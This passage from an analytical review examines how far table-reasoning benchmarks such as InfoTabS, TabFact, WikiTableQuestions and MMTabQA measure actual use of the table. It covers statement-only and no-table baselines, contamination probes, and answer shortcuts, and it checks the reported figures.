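The second probe keeps the table the same and changes the statement. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues altered names, numbers, dates and similar details in true and false statements, leaving out the neutral ones. Some edits preserve the label. For example, it is false that a 125-minute film runs for "over 3 hours", and it is still false if the 3 becomes a 4. Other edits reverse the label, such as changing the album's length from 46 minutes to 56. A model that checks statements against the table should do about equally well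 on both kinds.

On examples from the standard test set, the full-input model scored 68.9% before edits, 69.6% after edits that preserved the label and 51.5% after edits that reversed it. The statement-only model scored 63.5%, 60.3% and 31.0% under the same three conditions. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues conclude that the full-input model ignores the information in the statement and relies on sentence structure.

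This is too strong, as the paper's own results on the training examples show. The full-input model got 99.4% of the originals right. If it had ignored the edits, it would have kept its old predictions and got nearly every reversed example wrong, but it got 53.9% of them right. The statement-only model got 19.2%, so the new wording alone can explain only part of this. The full-input model presumably compared the rest with the table, though far less reliably than its original score suggests.

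### Altering the table

The third probe is the most direct, because it changes the table and can leave the statement unchanged. The statement that the album came out at the end of 1979 is false when the table gives a March release date. Changing the month to December makes the statement true, so the prediction should change from contradiction to entailment. As with Osaka in the office table, memorised facts would now mislead the model.

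Three annotators made such label-reversing changes by hand. The researchers also made altered tables that preserved the label, mostly by swapping. They might give the album the 125-minute length of the film *Bridesmaids*, for instance, and move a statement about the film's running time along with it. Accuracy in percent, again without neutral statements:

| Examples and model | Original table | Altered, same label | Altered, reversed label |
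|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test set, full input | 72.0 | 69.7 | 44.0 |
| Standard test set, statement only | 60.9 | 58.2 | 27.7 |
| Training set, full input | 94.4 | 78.5 | 48.7 |
| Training set, statement only | 99.9 | 82.2 | 0.1 |

The 0.1% is a useful check on the method, because a model that can't see the table has to repeat its old answer. The full-input model did much better, but its counterfactual gap on the test examples was still 28 points. Bad labels can explain some of that gap but not most of it, since the new labels were about 87% accurate according to the annotators' cross-checks.

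Gupta, Bhat and colleagues compared each altered example with its original to try to separate errors caused by the model's pretrained knowledge from those caused by the wording of the statement. In 33.1% of the test pairs, the full-input model was right before the change and wrong after it, and the statement-only model was also right on the original. Clues in the wording could explain these failures. In another 11.8%, the full-input model failed in the same way, but the statement-only model was wrong on the original. The researchers attribute these failures to pretrained knowledge, because wording clues would not have led to the right answer on the original.

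The opposite pattern weakens this argument. In 11.4% of pairs, the statement-only model was wrong on the original, and the full-input model was wrong on the original but right on the altered version. If the full-input model relied on memory of the real facts, it should do better on real tables than on false ones, making the first pattern much more common than the second. The two were about equally common, as one would expect from an unreliable model. The small loss on label-preserving changes, 2.3 points, also suggests that memory had little effect, because many of those tables were false too. RoBERTa may well have used some memorised facts, but these numbers are much better evidence that it often failed to follow the table. Combining the figures shows that it was right on both versions in only about 27% of the pairs.

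Extra training on the probes did not solve the problem. After training on 300 altered tables, the model's score on reversed labels rose from 44.0% to 52.1%, but its score on the standard test set fell from 74.9% to 67.3%. Training on edited statements had a similar effect. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) uses altered facts to test newer models on relational databases.

### TabFact without the table

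Chen and colleagues trained BERT on TabFact's statements alone to test whether rewriting true statements into false ones had kept clues to the labels out of the dataset. This model scored 50.5% on the test set, about chance for two labels, while their best BERT model with the table scored 65.1%. People scored 92.1% on a smaller sample.

BERT's failure to find clues in the statements is weak evidence that there were none, even though this looks like a clear success for rewriting compared with the 60.5% on InfoTabS, where chance is only a third. One of the BERT versions that received the table scored 50.4%. It got the cells as a plain sequence, without connecting words to make them read like sentences, and learned nothing from them. BERT's failure also doesn't show how many of these statements about Wikipedia tables a current model could judge from memory.

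A true-or-false benchmark can also reward a model for not finding evidence. *TableSeek* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Qwen3-30B on 1,000 TabFact statements for which a search program first had to find the right table among 1,695. One search method ranked the right table first for 51.9% of the statements, yet the model's accuracy was 72.1%. It was right on 48.9% of the true statements, which implies about 95% on the false ones if there were equal numbers of each. A model that answers "false" whenever it sees no support will produce this pattern, and it will be marked correct on false statements even when it has the wrong table.

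### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the InfoTabS statement-only baseline, or of the row-deletion and altered-table probes, on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up, *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2023), tested language models on InfoTabS statements edited with typos, negations, paraphrases, and changed numbers and places. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 fell from 69.5% on the original statements to 57.6% on the edited ones, and LLaMA-2-70B from 62.8% to 53.3%. These models received instructions instead of training on InfoTabS, so the habits of its crowd workers are an unlikely cause of the drops, and trouble with typos and numbers is a simpler explanation.

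*CoReTab* (2026) reports full-input scores of 69.5% on InfoTabS and 77.0% on TabFact for a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B that was trained on a collection of table tasks and read the tables as images. Without a table-free score for the same model, it is unclear how much of the 69.5% depends on the table.

In *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) build the altered-table probe into the benchmark. They took real claims from 180 scientific papers and edited the tables and figures behind them, so that most claims appear once with supporting evidence and once with evidence that doesn't support them. For these claims, the wording is identical both times, so it can't give the label away. Pair accuracy, a strict score for this design, gives credit only when a system judges both versions correctly, so a system that ignored the evidence would score zero.

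The paired design created a new shortcut. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this dataset in which the best systems reached a pair accuracy of 98.1%. The six top-ranked systems all used the pairing, typically by comparing the two versions of the evidence and giving them opposite labels. The best system that judged each version separately scored 73.8%. RoBERTa's 27% on altered InfoTabS tables is the same kind of measure. The datasets differ too much for an exact comparison, but the newer systems are clearly much better at basing their judgments on the evidence provided.

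## WikiTableQuestions and TAT-QA without the table

Statement verification has only two or three possible answers. Most table questions are open-ended, so a correct answer without the table is harder to explain as a lucky guess. Researchers have studied such answers mainly on two benchmarks. WikiTableQuestions (2015) covers Wikipedia tables, and many of its questions require counting, comparison or arithmetic. TAT-QA (2021) covers tables and short texts from companies' financial reports.

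Memory should help more with WikiTableQuestions' Wikipedia tables than with TAT-QA's financial ones. Most models train on Wikipedia, and many of its facts also appear on other websites, while a figure from a company's accounts may appear in only a few documents. *CLADE* (2026) gives a rough idea of the advantage for medical facts. Qwen2.5-7B had to pick the disease that a drug treats from five options. It was right 84.2% of the time when the drug's Wikipedia article named the disease, and 44.0% when it did not. Some of that difference is probably because well-known drugs have fuller articles and more coverage elsewhere.

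A model can use memorised facts only if the question makes clear what it is about. One WikiTableQuestions item asks how long Aurelie Rivard took to finish a particular swimming final at the 2012 Paralympics, which a model could in principle have memorised. Another asks in how many games the winning team scored more than 4 points. Without the table, a model can't tell which games the question means, so memorised football results don't help. The same is true of a question about the change in revenue from 2018 to 2019 that doesn't name the company.

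### Removing the table or only the relevant cells

Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024), in *FREB-TQA*, tested six systems on 1,562 questions from WikiTableQuestions and 539 from TAT-QA. All were reasoning questions, and the TAT-QA ones could be answered from the table alone. In the no-table condition, a dummy table with a single cell containing "None" replaced the real one. In another condition, the researchers kept the table but deleted the cells needed for the answer. The exact-match scores, in percent, were:

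| System | WikiTableQuestions: full table | Relevant cells removed | No table | TAT-QA: full table | Relevant cells removed | No table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 42.06 | 16.52 | 6.95 | 36.17 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Binder | 45.67 | 11.62 | 6.86 | 37.65 | 1.01 | 0 |
| OmniTab | 58.12 | 12.55 | 7.76 | 10.02 | 6.12 | 3.90 |
| TAPEX | 52.26 | 9.57 | 8.84 | 9.65 | 5.38 | 3.53 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 35.92 | 11.91 | 7.44 | | | |
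| TaPas | 47.02 | 8.21 | 2.80 | | | |

TAPEX and OmniTab are networks trained to produce an answer directly from a question and table. TaPas selects cells and an operation such as counting, and Binder uses GPT-3.5 to write a query that a program then runs on the table. Blank entries mark systems that scored below 4% on TAT-QA even with the table.

All six systems clearly needed the tables. Their few correct answers without them look more like guesses than recalled facts, because TAPEX did better than GPT-3.5. TAPEX is built on BART, a much smaller and older model that should store far fewer facts about sport and elections. But TAPEX had trained on WikiTableQuestions and could have learned which answers are common there, while GPT-3.5 had only three examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 may also have been able to produce more correct answers than it did, since a model told to answer from a table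 containing only "None" may well output "None".

Every system scored higher with the remaining cells than with no table, and GPT-3.5 gained almost ten points on WikiTableQuestions. The office table from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose the question is which office has the most staff, and we delete the staff figures. A random guess among the four cities, which are still in the table, is right a quarter of the time. The rows also run from the largest office to the smallest, so choosing the top one gives the right answer. If the question is how many offices opened after 2010, and deleting the two relevant dates leaves visible gaps, a model can count the gaps.

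Some questions may also have remained answerable after the deletion. For WikiTableQuestions, a language model chose which cells were relevant. Zhou and colleagues asked three annotators to judge, for 100 of these choices, whether deleting the cells made the question unanswerable. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 16.52% is therefore an uncertain mixture of guessing, inference and ordinary table reading. The deleted rows in InfoTabS raised a similar problem.

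### The missing lookup questions

Reasoning questions are a poor test of memorised facts. A website may give Rivard's time, but probably no website gives the difference in attendance between two particular cup ties, which is the answer to another WikiTableQuestions item. The 6.95% is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-3.5 would do on the benchmark's lookup questions.

In *Texts or Images?*, the same group (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2025) later gave twelve small models 1,600 lookup and reasoning questions from six datasets, including WikiTableQuestions, without the tables. On average, the models correctly answered 7.9% of the lookup questions and 2.8% of the reasoning questions. The highest score was 16.5%, by InternVL2-8B on lookup questions about large tables.

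These figures are probably lower than those of a typical model of the time. To limit contamination, the researchers used only models that scored 20% or less in every category when given only the question, and also when given only the table. They then dropped every question that any of the models had answered from either one alone, which left 84% of the data. This makes the remaining questions harder for those twelve models to answer from partial input, but a model with more knowledge could still answer some from memory.

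The test without the question is unusual, and it can detect guessing that a no-table baseline would miss. A small table leaves few plausible answers to guess from. Qwen2-7B answered 32 of the 400 reasoning questions about small tables when it saw only the table, but just 4 when it saw only the question.

### A shortcut called 2019

Zhou and colleagues found that the answer was "2019" for every TAT-QA question that TAPEX and OmniTab still got right after the deletions. They concluded that the benchmark's answers are unevenly distributed and that both systems had learned this in training. If the reports cover 2018 and 2019 and most of the companies are growing, 2019 would be a good guess for any question about which year had the higher figure.

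With the relevant cells removed, OmniTab answered 33 of the 539 questions correctly (6.12%). If the answer to all 33 was "2019", a program that always printed "2019" would score at least 6%. TAPEX scored only 9.65% with the full table, so most of its apparent ability on TAT-QA could come from this one answer.

GPT-3.5 scored zero without the table, worse than that simple program. A test of GPT-3.5 alone would have missed TAT-QA's question-only shortcut, because GPT-3.5 hadn't learned it.

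### Row position and changed values

A no-table baseline can't detect shortcuts based on row position, because its input has no rows. To test for these shortcuts, Zhou and colleagues moved the relevant rows to random positions. In the office table, a model that finds the largest office by taking the top row would answer incorrectly once the Tokyo row moved down. They had already removed questions with words such as "first", "last" or "above", so row order should not have affected the correct answers.

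They measured the effect with the variation percentage, $(c + w)/N$, where $c$ is the number of answers that went from correct to wrong, $w$ is the number that went from wrong to correct, and $N$ is the number of questions. Since moving rows can change a model's answers for other reasons, they compared comparison questions, which use words such as "highest" or "lowest", with other questions. For TaPas, the variation was 10.98% on comparison questions and 4.04% on the others. For GPT-3.5, it was 16.62% and 16.40%.

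Zhou and colleagues took the positive gap for every system as evidence that they all use such shortcuts. That is plausible for TaPas, but GPT-3.5's gap was only 0.22 points, and comparison questions may be less stable because they involve more cells. A system can also do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. TaPas had the lowest no-table score on WikiTableQuestions, which the researchers had read as a sign that it relied most on cell values.

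Position affected lookup questions differently. On SQA, another set of questions about Wikipedia tables, all six systems lost 4.6 to 6.1 points when the row with the answer moved to the bottom third of the table. Moving it to the top third lowered scores by at most 2.2 points and slightly raised them for two systems. The systems seem to have trouble finding cells further down, which lowers their scores on long tables but doesn't help them answer without reading the table.

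Deleting cells and moving rows still leave open how far a model follows the values when they are all present. For this, annotators cut each table down to the cells needed for the calculation and changed one or two values so that the correct answer changed. GPT-3.5 got 51.7% of the WikiTableQuestions items right before the change. If it had ignored the new values, all of those answers would have become wrong and the variation would have been at least 51.7%. It was 23.2%, so GPT-3.5 was right both times on at least 28.5% of the questions. For Binder, which runs a query on the table, the same calculation gives at least 36.3%. (ContraTable later applied paired changes to whole databases.)

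### Is 5% a sign of familiarity with Wikipedia?

Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, made similar changes for twelve versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral. In their example, a table lists an athlete's results, and the question asks for the first venue of the Asian Games. The answer is Bangkok. These are the average exact-match scores on WikiTableQuestions:

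| Condition | Answer cell in the example | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | Bangkok, Thailand | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| No table | | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Answer removed | (empty) | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Plausible substitute | Beijing | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Random string | r@nD0m v@1u3 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

In the last two conditions, the new value counts as the correct answer. The large models' score fell by about 15 points with a plausible substitute, as one would expect if they sometimes answered from memory instead of from the table. It fell more with the random string. Memory can't explain that difference, since both replacements contradict the real fact equally. The models were probably less likely to give an answer that looked like a corrupted cell.

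Some of the new reference answers may be wrong too. The researchers selected tables that contained the answer, but a number can be there by coincidence. If the answer to a counting question is 4 and an unrelated cell contains a 4, changing that cell to 5 also changes the reference answer to 5, but the correct count is still 4. A model that counts correctly would then get no credit.

Bhandari and colleagues argue that the 5% score without a table indicates a bias towards Wikipedia data, since the same models scored about zero without the table on TAT-QA and on SciTab, a set of claims about tables in scientific papers. They suggest that the models' prior exposure to Wikipedia may inflate their scores on WikiTableQuestions.

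The no-table test used 204 questions, so 5% is about ten correct answers per model. The tests that changed or removed the answer used 141 questions, so the two-point difference between the no-table and no-answer results is too small to interpret.

Ten correct answers are also easy to get without knowing anything about the tables. If one question in ten names two candidates, guessing between them gives 5% overall. Small counts are another source of lucky answers. *CLADE* uses a standard correction for guessing that helps here. Suppose a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right each time. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)c$, which gives

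$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

In *CLADE*, the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B picked the right disease 25.1% of the time when the drug's Wikipedia article did not name it. With five options, the chance of guessing correctly, $c$, is 0.2, so the model recalled only about 6% of these facts. For the large models on WikiTableQuestions, accuracy $a$ is 0.05. They would have recalled about 2% of the answers if $c$ were 0.03 and none if it were 0.05, but Bhandari and colleagues did not measure $c$.

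The comparison with the other two datasets doesn't strengthen the argument. SciTab asks for one of three labels, so random guessing should score about 33%, yet the models scored 0% without the table and only 10% to 13% with it. They must have failed to give a valid label most of the time, so these scores don't measure their knowledge. TAT-QA is a fairer comparison, but a guess is very unlikely to match an exact sum of money or percentage, and its questions may not identify the company.

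However, the no-table score can miss knowledge that the models have. The first Asian Games took place in New Delhi in 1951, but in the researchers' own example, a model that used this knowledge to answer without the table would be marked wrong. The models are probably familiar with Wikipedia, but the 5% score is poor evidence for it. A better test would be to check whether the ten or so correct answers are obscure names or numbers like 2 and 3.

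### Scores from newer benchmarks

Models can score far higher without any evidence when the questions name their subjects. *TANQ* (Akhtar, Pang and colleagues, 2024) asks questions about Wikipedia topics that need a whole table as the answer, such as the members of Black Sabbath with their years of birth and instruments. PaLM-2 reached an F1 score of 47.6 from memory alone. GPT-4o scored 24.6 from memory and 45.9 when it received the evidence mixed with some irrelevant documents. The scoring gives partial credit for near misses in names and numbers, so these figures are not comparable with exact-match scores. PaLM-2 had also helped to check and reword the dataset. Even so, PaLM-2 without documents matched GPT-4o with them, so high scores on Wikipedia-based benchmarks may reflect memory rather than use of the evidence.

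Later results depend heavily on the subject and the type of answer. Memory helps much less with little-known facts. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Qwen3-30B predicted only 2.0% of hidden table facts exactly. The paper concludes that the model's own knowledge explains almost none of its fact-checking system's score.

The highest no-table scores come from multiple-choice questions. Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, wrote 500 of them about tables in the technical standards for mobile networks. The prompt gave the number of the table and the title of the document, so a model that had memorised the standard would know where the answer was. Each model answered 16 times, and its most frequent answer counted. Some of the results, in percent:

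| Model | No table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on telecom standards | 58.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6 | 91.8 |

A model can answer correctly without the table by guessing, but Ezzakri and colleagues write that it can only do so if it saw the document in training. The correction above would reduce GPT-OSS-120B's 40.6% to about 21% known answers if each question has four options, or about 26% if each has five.

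For the third row, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on telecom documents and tables, including some tables from the benchmark, but on none of its questions or answers. The model's no-table score more than doubled, and removing the table now lowered its score by only 7 points instead of 23. Checking the training data for copies of the test questions would not have revealed a problem. An engineer who knows the standards by heart would also do well on this test, so the 58% is a problem only for someone who wants to measure table reading.

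These scores follow no simple upward trend, partly because the benchmarks are so different. The models are also well behind the current frontier. GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o-mini on MuSiQue when given only the question, so the 5% to 7% on WikiTableQuestions is not a good estimate for today's best models.

### Was it the table or the fact?

If a model gives Rivard's time without the table, it may have memorised the table from Wikipedia or learned the time from a news report, and a no-table score can't show which. The most direct way to find out is to search the training data, as *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* did for Tabula-8B, a model trained on about 4 million public tables. Its searches used datasets for predicting one column from the others, but they found a clear example of each case.

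In a dataset on women's employment, Tabula-8B predicted who was in work with 99.6% accuracy. All 753 test rows were in its training data, with the answers. In a dataset of Peloton exercise bike workouts, it predicted the day of the week from the date with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers found no Peloton records in the training data, but they found 844 matches in unrelated tables for one of the test dates, 30 November 2021, together with "Tuesday". The model could have learned that date's weekday without seeing the test table, although it might also have worked out the day from the calendar.

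Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to probe the model, for example by asking for details that are hard to learn from any other source. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced column names such as "ST_Slope" and "RestingECG" from a well-known heart disease dataset. General medical knowledge would not supply those exact spellings. GPT-4o also produced realistic rows, but these are weaker evidence that the dataset was in its training data, because a model with some medical knowledge can invent realistic patients.

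Tests that demand word-for-word recall miss a lot. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, therefore used multiple-choice questions. In a completion question, the model sees a row with some values hidden and chooses the right values from five options. In an existence question, it chooses the real row from five complete ones. The researchers repeated the questions on altered versions of the dataset. Applied to the office table, the versions would look like this:

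| Version | Japan row | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Japan, Tokyo, 85, 2004 | Everything |
| Like | Japan, Lima, 40, 2004 | How common each value is in its column |
| Swapped | Kenya, Lima, 25, 2015 | The pattern of the rows, with values consistently exchanged |
| Obfuscated | A, B, 85, 2004, under the headings f1 to f4 | The pattern of the rows, without meaningful names |

They compared each model with random guessing and with two baselines that use the frequencies of the values. A model counted as contaminated if it beat random guessing on the real version by a statistically significant margin. By this rule, some models were contaminated on four of eight public datasets, including Adult (census records) and Titanic (a passenger list). In the earlier tests for word-for-word recall, six models had each failed to reproduce a single row of Adult in 250 attempts.

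That threshold is low for the question at hand, because a model could complete "Japan, ?, 85, 2004" with "Tokyo" without having seen the office table. Silvestri and colleagues accept that beating random guessing is only weak evidence, and they look to the altered versions for stronger support. A model that still did well on the obfuscated version could not be relying on what the names mean. On Titanic, however, accuracy dropped sharply when the names were gone. Either a memorised passenger list or general knowledge could explain the drop, because both depend on the names.

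A negative result on the test doesn't show that a dataset is uncontaminated, either. No model showed contamination on Mushroom, which has been public since 1981, and Silvestri and colleagues say they may have failed to detect it. They did not test any question-answering benchmarks. For WikiTableQuestions, the most useful questions would be about details that few people would repeat outside the table, such as Rivard swimming in lane 8. A model that could list every finalist's lane would probably have seen the table, whereas it could have learned her time from other coverage of the race.

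## MMTabQA: table questions without the images

A no-table baseline leaves only the question. MMTabQA allows a milder test because its tables keep most of their text, with pictures replacing only some of the names. Mathur and colleagues built it in 2024 from four existing sets of questions about Wikipedia tables: WikiTableQuestions; WikiSQL, which has simpler questions that a short database query can answer; FeTaQA, which asks for answers in full sentences; and HybridQA, which adds passages of text about the things named in the table. Together they supplied 69,740 questions about 25,026 tables.

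Names in Wikipedia tables often link to an article, and the article usually has a picture. The researchers followed these links and replaced the names with the pictures, such as a face for a person, a badge for a football club or a flag for a country. To keep the pictures recognisable, they reviewed more than 1,500 kinds of entity by hand and used page views to select the popular ones. They dropped tables in which no column was at least 30% pictures. They capped every column at 75% pictures, so even a column of club badges has some names in plain text.

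Three annotators then checked the pictures in 1,000 of the tables. Depending on the source, they judged that 97% to nearly 100% of the pictures clearly represented the entity. However, they had the original name next to each picture, and agreeing that a badge belongs to a named club is much easier than naming the club from the badge.

### Four types of question

Mathur and colleagues sorted the questions by where the hidden name comes in. The examples below are from their slides; the last is slightly shortened.

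| Type | Where the pictured entity comes in | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The question names it | Which university has the most in undergraduate enrollment after Cornell University? | University of Pennsylvania |
| Answer-mention | The answer names it | What college did the player for the Hamilton Tiger-Cats go to? | California PA |
| Implicit | Only the steps in between involve it | How many teams scored exactly 38 points? | 1 |
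| Visual | The question describes its picture | How many golds did Jamaica, Colombia and the country with a green, red, white and yellow flag win? | 12 |

In the first example, a logo has replaced Cornell's name in the table. In the second, the table lists players that Canadian football teams drafted. It gives the Hamilton player's name in text but his college only as a logo, which GPT-4o took for the University of Louisiana at Lafayette's. *MMTABREAL* (Trivedi, Titiya and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same four types for a later benchmark with hand-written questions.

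The sorting for the explicit and answer-mention types was mechanical. A question counts as explicit if it contains a name that a picture has replaced, even if no one needs the picture to answer it. For example, a reader who has never seen Cornell's logo can answer the Cornell question. "After Cornell" implies that Cornell has the most undergraduates, so the answer is the university with the second-largest number in that column. That is the University of Pennsylvania, which appears in plain text with 10,337 undergraduates.

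### From placeholders to names

Mathur and colleagues gave models the same questions under five conditions:

- In the no-image condition, a numbered tag such as ENTITY-1 stands in for each picture.
- In the captioning condition, a vision model guesses the name behind each picture and describes it, and a text model answers from these notes.
- In the screenshot condition, the whole table is a single image.
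- In the interleaved condition, the table is text, with the pictures in their cells.
- In the oracle condition, the original names are back in place.

GPT-4o took part in all of these except captioning. For WikiTableQuestions and WikiSQL, the researchers scored answers by substring match on a sample of the questions. These are GPT-4o's scores, in percent:

| Questions | No images | Screenshot | Interleaved | Oracle names |
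|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions, explicit | 57.45 | 64.6 | 72.47 | 87.80 |
| WikiTableQuestions, answer-mention | 38.02 | 39.60 | 49.26 | 84.86 |
| WikiTableQuestions, implicit | 70.83 | 67.00 | 69.6 | 84.55 |
| WikiTableQuestions, visual | 42.40 | 51.8 | 47.6 | |
| WikiSQL, explicit | 52.57 | 55 | 66.5 | 85.57 |
| WikiSQL, answer-mention | 43.86 | 43.20 | 48.93 | 82.71 |
| WikiSQL, implicit | 72.38 | 62.22 | 57.77 | 79.05 |
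| WikiSQL, visual | 39.00 | 54.4 | 54 | |

Visual questions have no oracle score because a name in a cell doesn't tell a model what the flag looks like.

On the explicit questions from WikiTableQuestions, the interleaved pictures raised GPT-4o's score by 15 points, about half the 30-point gain from the names. On answer-mention questions, the gain from the pictures was about a quarter of the gain from the names, which makes sense because the model has to produce the name itself. On implicit questions, the pictures didn't help.

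The preprint reports these figures inconsistently. Its text gives GPT-4o's interleaved scores on explicit and answer-mention questions as 60.6% and 42.6%, but its main table and appendix both give 72.47% and 49.26% (or 49.27%). The appendix also swaps the labels of the implicit and answer-mention columns for both datasets. The sample sizes show that the main table's labels are correct. The researchers sampled about 20% of each question type, or 555 answer-mention and 576 implicit questions from WikiTableQuestions. The main table's answer-mention score of 38.02% is 211 out of 555, and its implicit score of 70.83% is 408 out of 576.

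Mathur and colleagues' project page repeats the paper's no-image and oracle scores for GPT-4o but gives different screenshot scores, including 50.60% instead of 39.60% on answer-mention questions. The no-image and oracle scores are therefore safer to rely on. The conference proceedings list a second version of the paper, which is the better source for exact figures.

No whole number of correct answers out of 705, the size of the explicit sample, gives 72.47%, so the interleaved score must come from a different and probably smaller set of questions. The researchers may have left out questions that GPT-4o refused to answer, which might also explain the lower figures in the text, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. For the WikiSQL implicit questions, however, the scores in all four columns are consistent with the benchmark's full set of 315.

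### Why the "lower bound" isn't one

Mathur and colleagues describe the no-image score as a lower bound, since models that can see the pictures should do better, and they say their results support this. But in the table above, the no-image score is higher than the scores in both picture conditions on the implicit questions from both datasets.

On WikiTableQuestions, the difference from the interleaved score is about one point, which is too small to mean much. The difference is far larger on WikiSQL, where GPT-4o answered 228 of the 315 implicit questions correctly without the pictures and 182 with them. Adding the pictures therefore turned at least 46 right answers wrong. This is unlikely to be due to chance. Even for the split most consistent with chance, 133 questions lost and 87 gained, a result at least that uneven would occur about twice in a thousand tries if the pictures made no difference.

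The idea of a bound assumes an ideal reader, who can ignore the pictures when they don't help and so never does worse with them. GPT-4o isn't such a reader, so its already high no-image score won't necessarily rise with more input.

The first is that many of the hidden names are easy to guess. The prompt asks for this directly: it tells the model to use real-world knowledge and to guess the replaced entities. The paper's sample prompt is about a truck-racing series, the 2005 NASCAR Craftsman Truck Series. Three of its rows, without the columns for sponsors and staff, look like this:

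| Team | Truck | Number | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Davis Racing | ENTITY-1 | 5 | ENTITY-2 |
| Bill Davis Racing | ENTITY-1 | 22 | ENTITY-14 |
| Bill Davis Racing | Toyota Tundra | 23 | ENTITY-24 |

ENTITY-1 is the Toyota Tundra. A model can guess this by inference from the rest of the table, because the cap on pictures left the name in the third row and one team is likely to race one kind of truck. The drivers are harder to identify, but the prompt gives the table's title, so a model with parametric knowledge of the 2005 season could work out that number 5 was Mike Skinner.

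Such guesses seem to succeed often, since GPT-4o scored 38% on answer-mention questions, where the correct answer is a name that a picture has replaced. Some of those names may also appear as text in other cells, so the model could pick from a short list. The paper doesn't separate questions where the name appears elsewhere in the table from those where it doesn't.

HybridQA gives models even more context for guessing the hidden entities because its passages describe them, although the researchers replaced the names there with tags as well. On explicit questions, Llama 3 70B scored 70.13% without the pictures and 75.47% with the real names. The gap was much wider on answer-mention questions, where the model had to write the name: it scored 39.91% without the pictures and 61.58% with the real names. Mathur and colleagues accept that the passages make the entities easier to identify and that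 this undermines the purpose of the task.

The no-image score includes part of the skill that MMTabQA is meant to test. The benchmark targets "knowledge-aware" reasoning, which includes using the rest of a row to work out what a picture shows. A person who sees a blurry university logo next to "Big Red" and "New York" would also use those words to identify Cornell. Subtracting the no-image score from the interleaved score therefore removes some of this reasoning along with any shortcuts.

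Other questions hardly depend on the images. For example, counting the teams that scored exactly 38 points requires only the points column. Ignoring the images on such questions probably accounts for much of the 70.83% score on implicit questions. In the WikiTableQuestions part of MMTabQA, 39% of all answers are numbers, and a model seldom has to name an entity to give a number.

The tags also carry information. The first two trucks above are both tagged ENTITY-1, so a model can tell they are the same truck without knowing which truck it is. For questions about how many different trucks a team used, or which row matches another, the tags are almost as useful as names. Replacing every picture with the same word, "[image]", would remove this information and might lower the score.

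These points explain a high no-image score, but not why the pictures would make a model worse. Refusals might be the reason. Mathur and colleagues report that GPT-4o refused some questions in the interleaved condition because of policy violations, and they suspect that its real ability is higher than its score. They don't say how many questions it refused or what the pictures showed. Photographs of people are a plausible cause, since developers often train models not to identify real people by their faces, and a model that sees only "ENTITY-2" has no face to identify. People make up 41% of the categorised pictures in the WikiTableQuestions part and 48% in the WikiSQL part.

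Gemini 1.5 Flash's results give some support to this explanation. It scored 62.22% on the WikiSQL implicit questions without pictures and 62.90% with them interleaved, so interleaving pictures doesn't cause a drop as large as GPT-4o's in every model. If refusals caused GPT-4o's drop, it reflects OpenAI's policy more than the model's ability to read tables.

The format itself makes the task harder, most clearly with screenshots. A model that reads a screenshot has to recognise every word and number and keep track of the rows, whereas the no-image condition supplies all of that as text. Gemini did worse with screenshots than without pictures on the implicit questions from both datasets (41.01% against 48.95%, and 52.38% against 62.22%). Its score on the answer-mention questions from WikiTableQuestions also fell slightly. The interleaved condition keeps the text as text, but the model has to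 handle many pictures at once, with an average of almost 18 different ones per table in the WikiTableQuestions part.

The researchers also sorted 720 of GPT-4o's wrong answers from the two picture conditions by cause. For implicit questions, 61% were errors in reasoning or reading the text, and 31% were failures to identify an entity. Even for answer-mention questions, reasoning and text errors were slightly more common than identification errors (48% and 44%). This fits the idea that the format is a burden, but doesn't prove it, because nobody sorted the errors from the oracle condition, which had all the names in place. GPT-4o still got 15% of the implicit questions wrong in that condition, and pictures can't have caused those errors.

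Finally, the prompts differ in more than the pictures. In the paper's samples, the no-image table separates columns with vertical bars, while the interleaved table uses brackets and semicolons. The interleaved prompt also opens with an instruction to answer in a sentence. A clean test of what the pictures add would keep the layout and wording the same and replace each picture with a tag.

### Taking the name out of the question

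Visual questions omit the entity's name from the question as well as the table, whereas an explicit question still contains a name such as "Cornell" even when the table doesn't. To make visual questions, Mathur and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 list the features of the relevant picture, choose some that set it apart from similar pictures in the table, and replace the name in the question with this description. They did this only for flags, logos, seals, coats of arms, posters and collages of landscapes.

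In the no-image condition, the model has neither the name nor the picture. GPT-4o scored 42.40% on these questions from WikiTableQuestions, 15 points below its no-image score on explicit questions. The gap cannot be read simply as the value of having the name in the question, for two reasons.

Three annotators checked 500 of the recast questions and judged 15.6% of them faulty. Most often, the faulty questions mentioned features that the picture didn't have (6.6%) or that other pictures in the table shared (6.4%). A few questions still gave the name away, for instance by describing a poster for *Star Wars* with the words "Star Wars". The slides by Mathur and colleagues give a figure of 21.46% for faulty questions, also from a check of 500.

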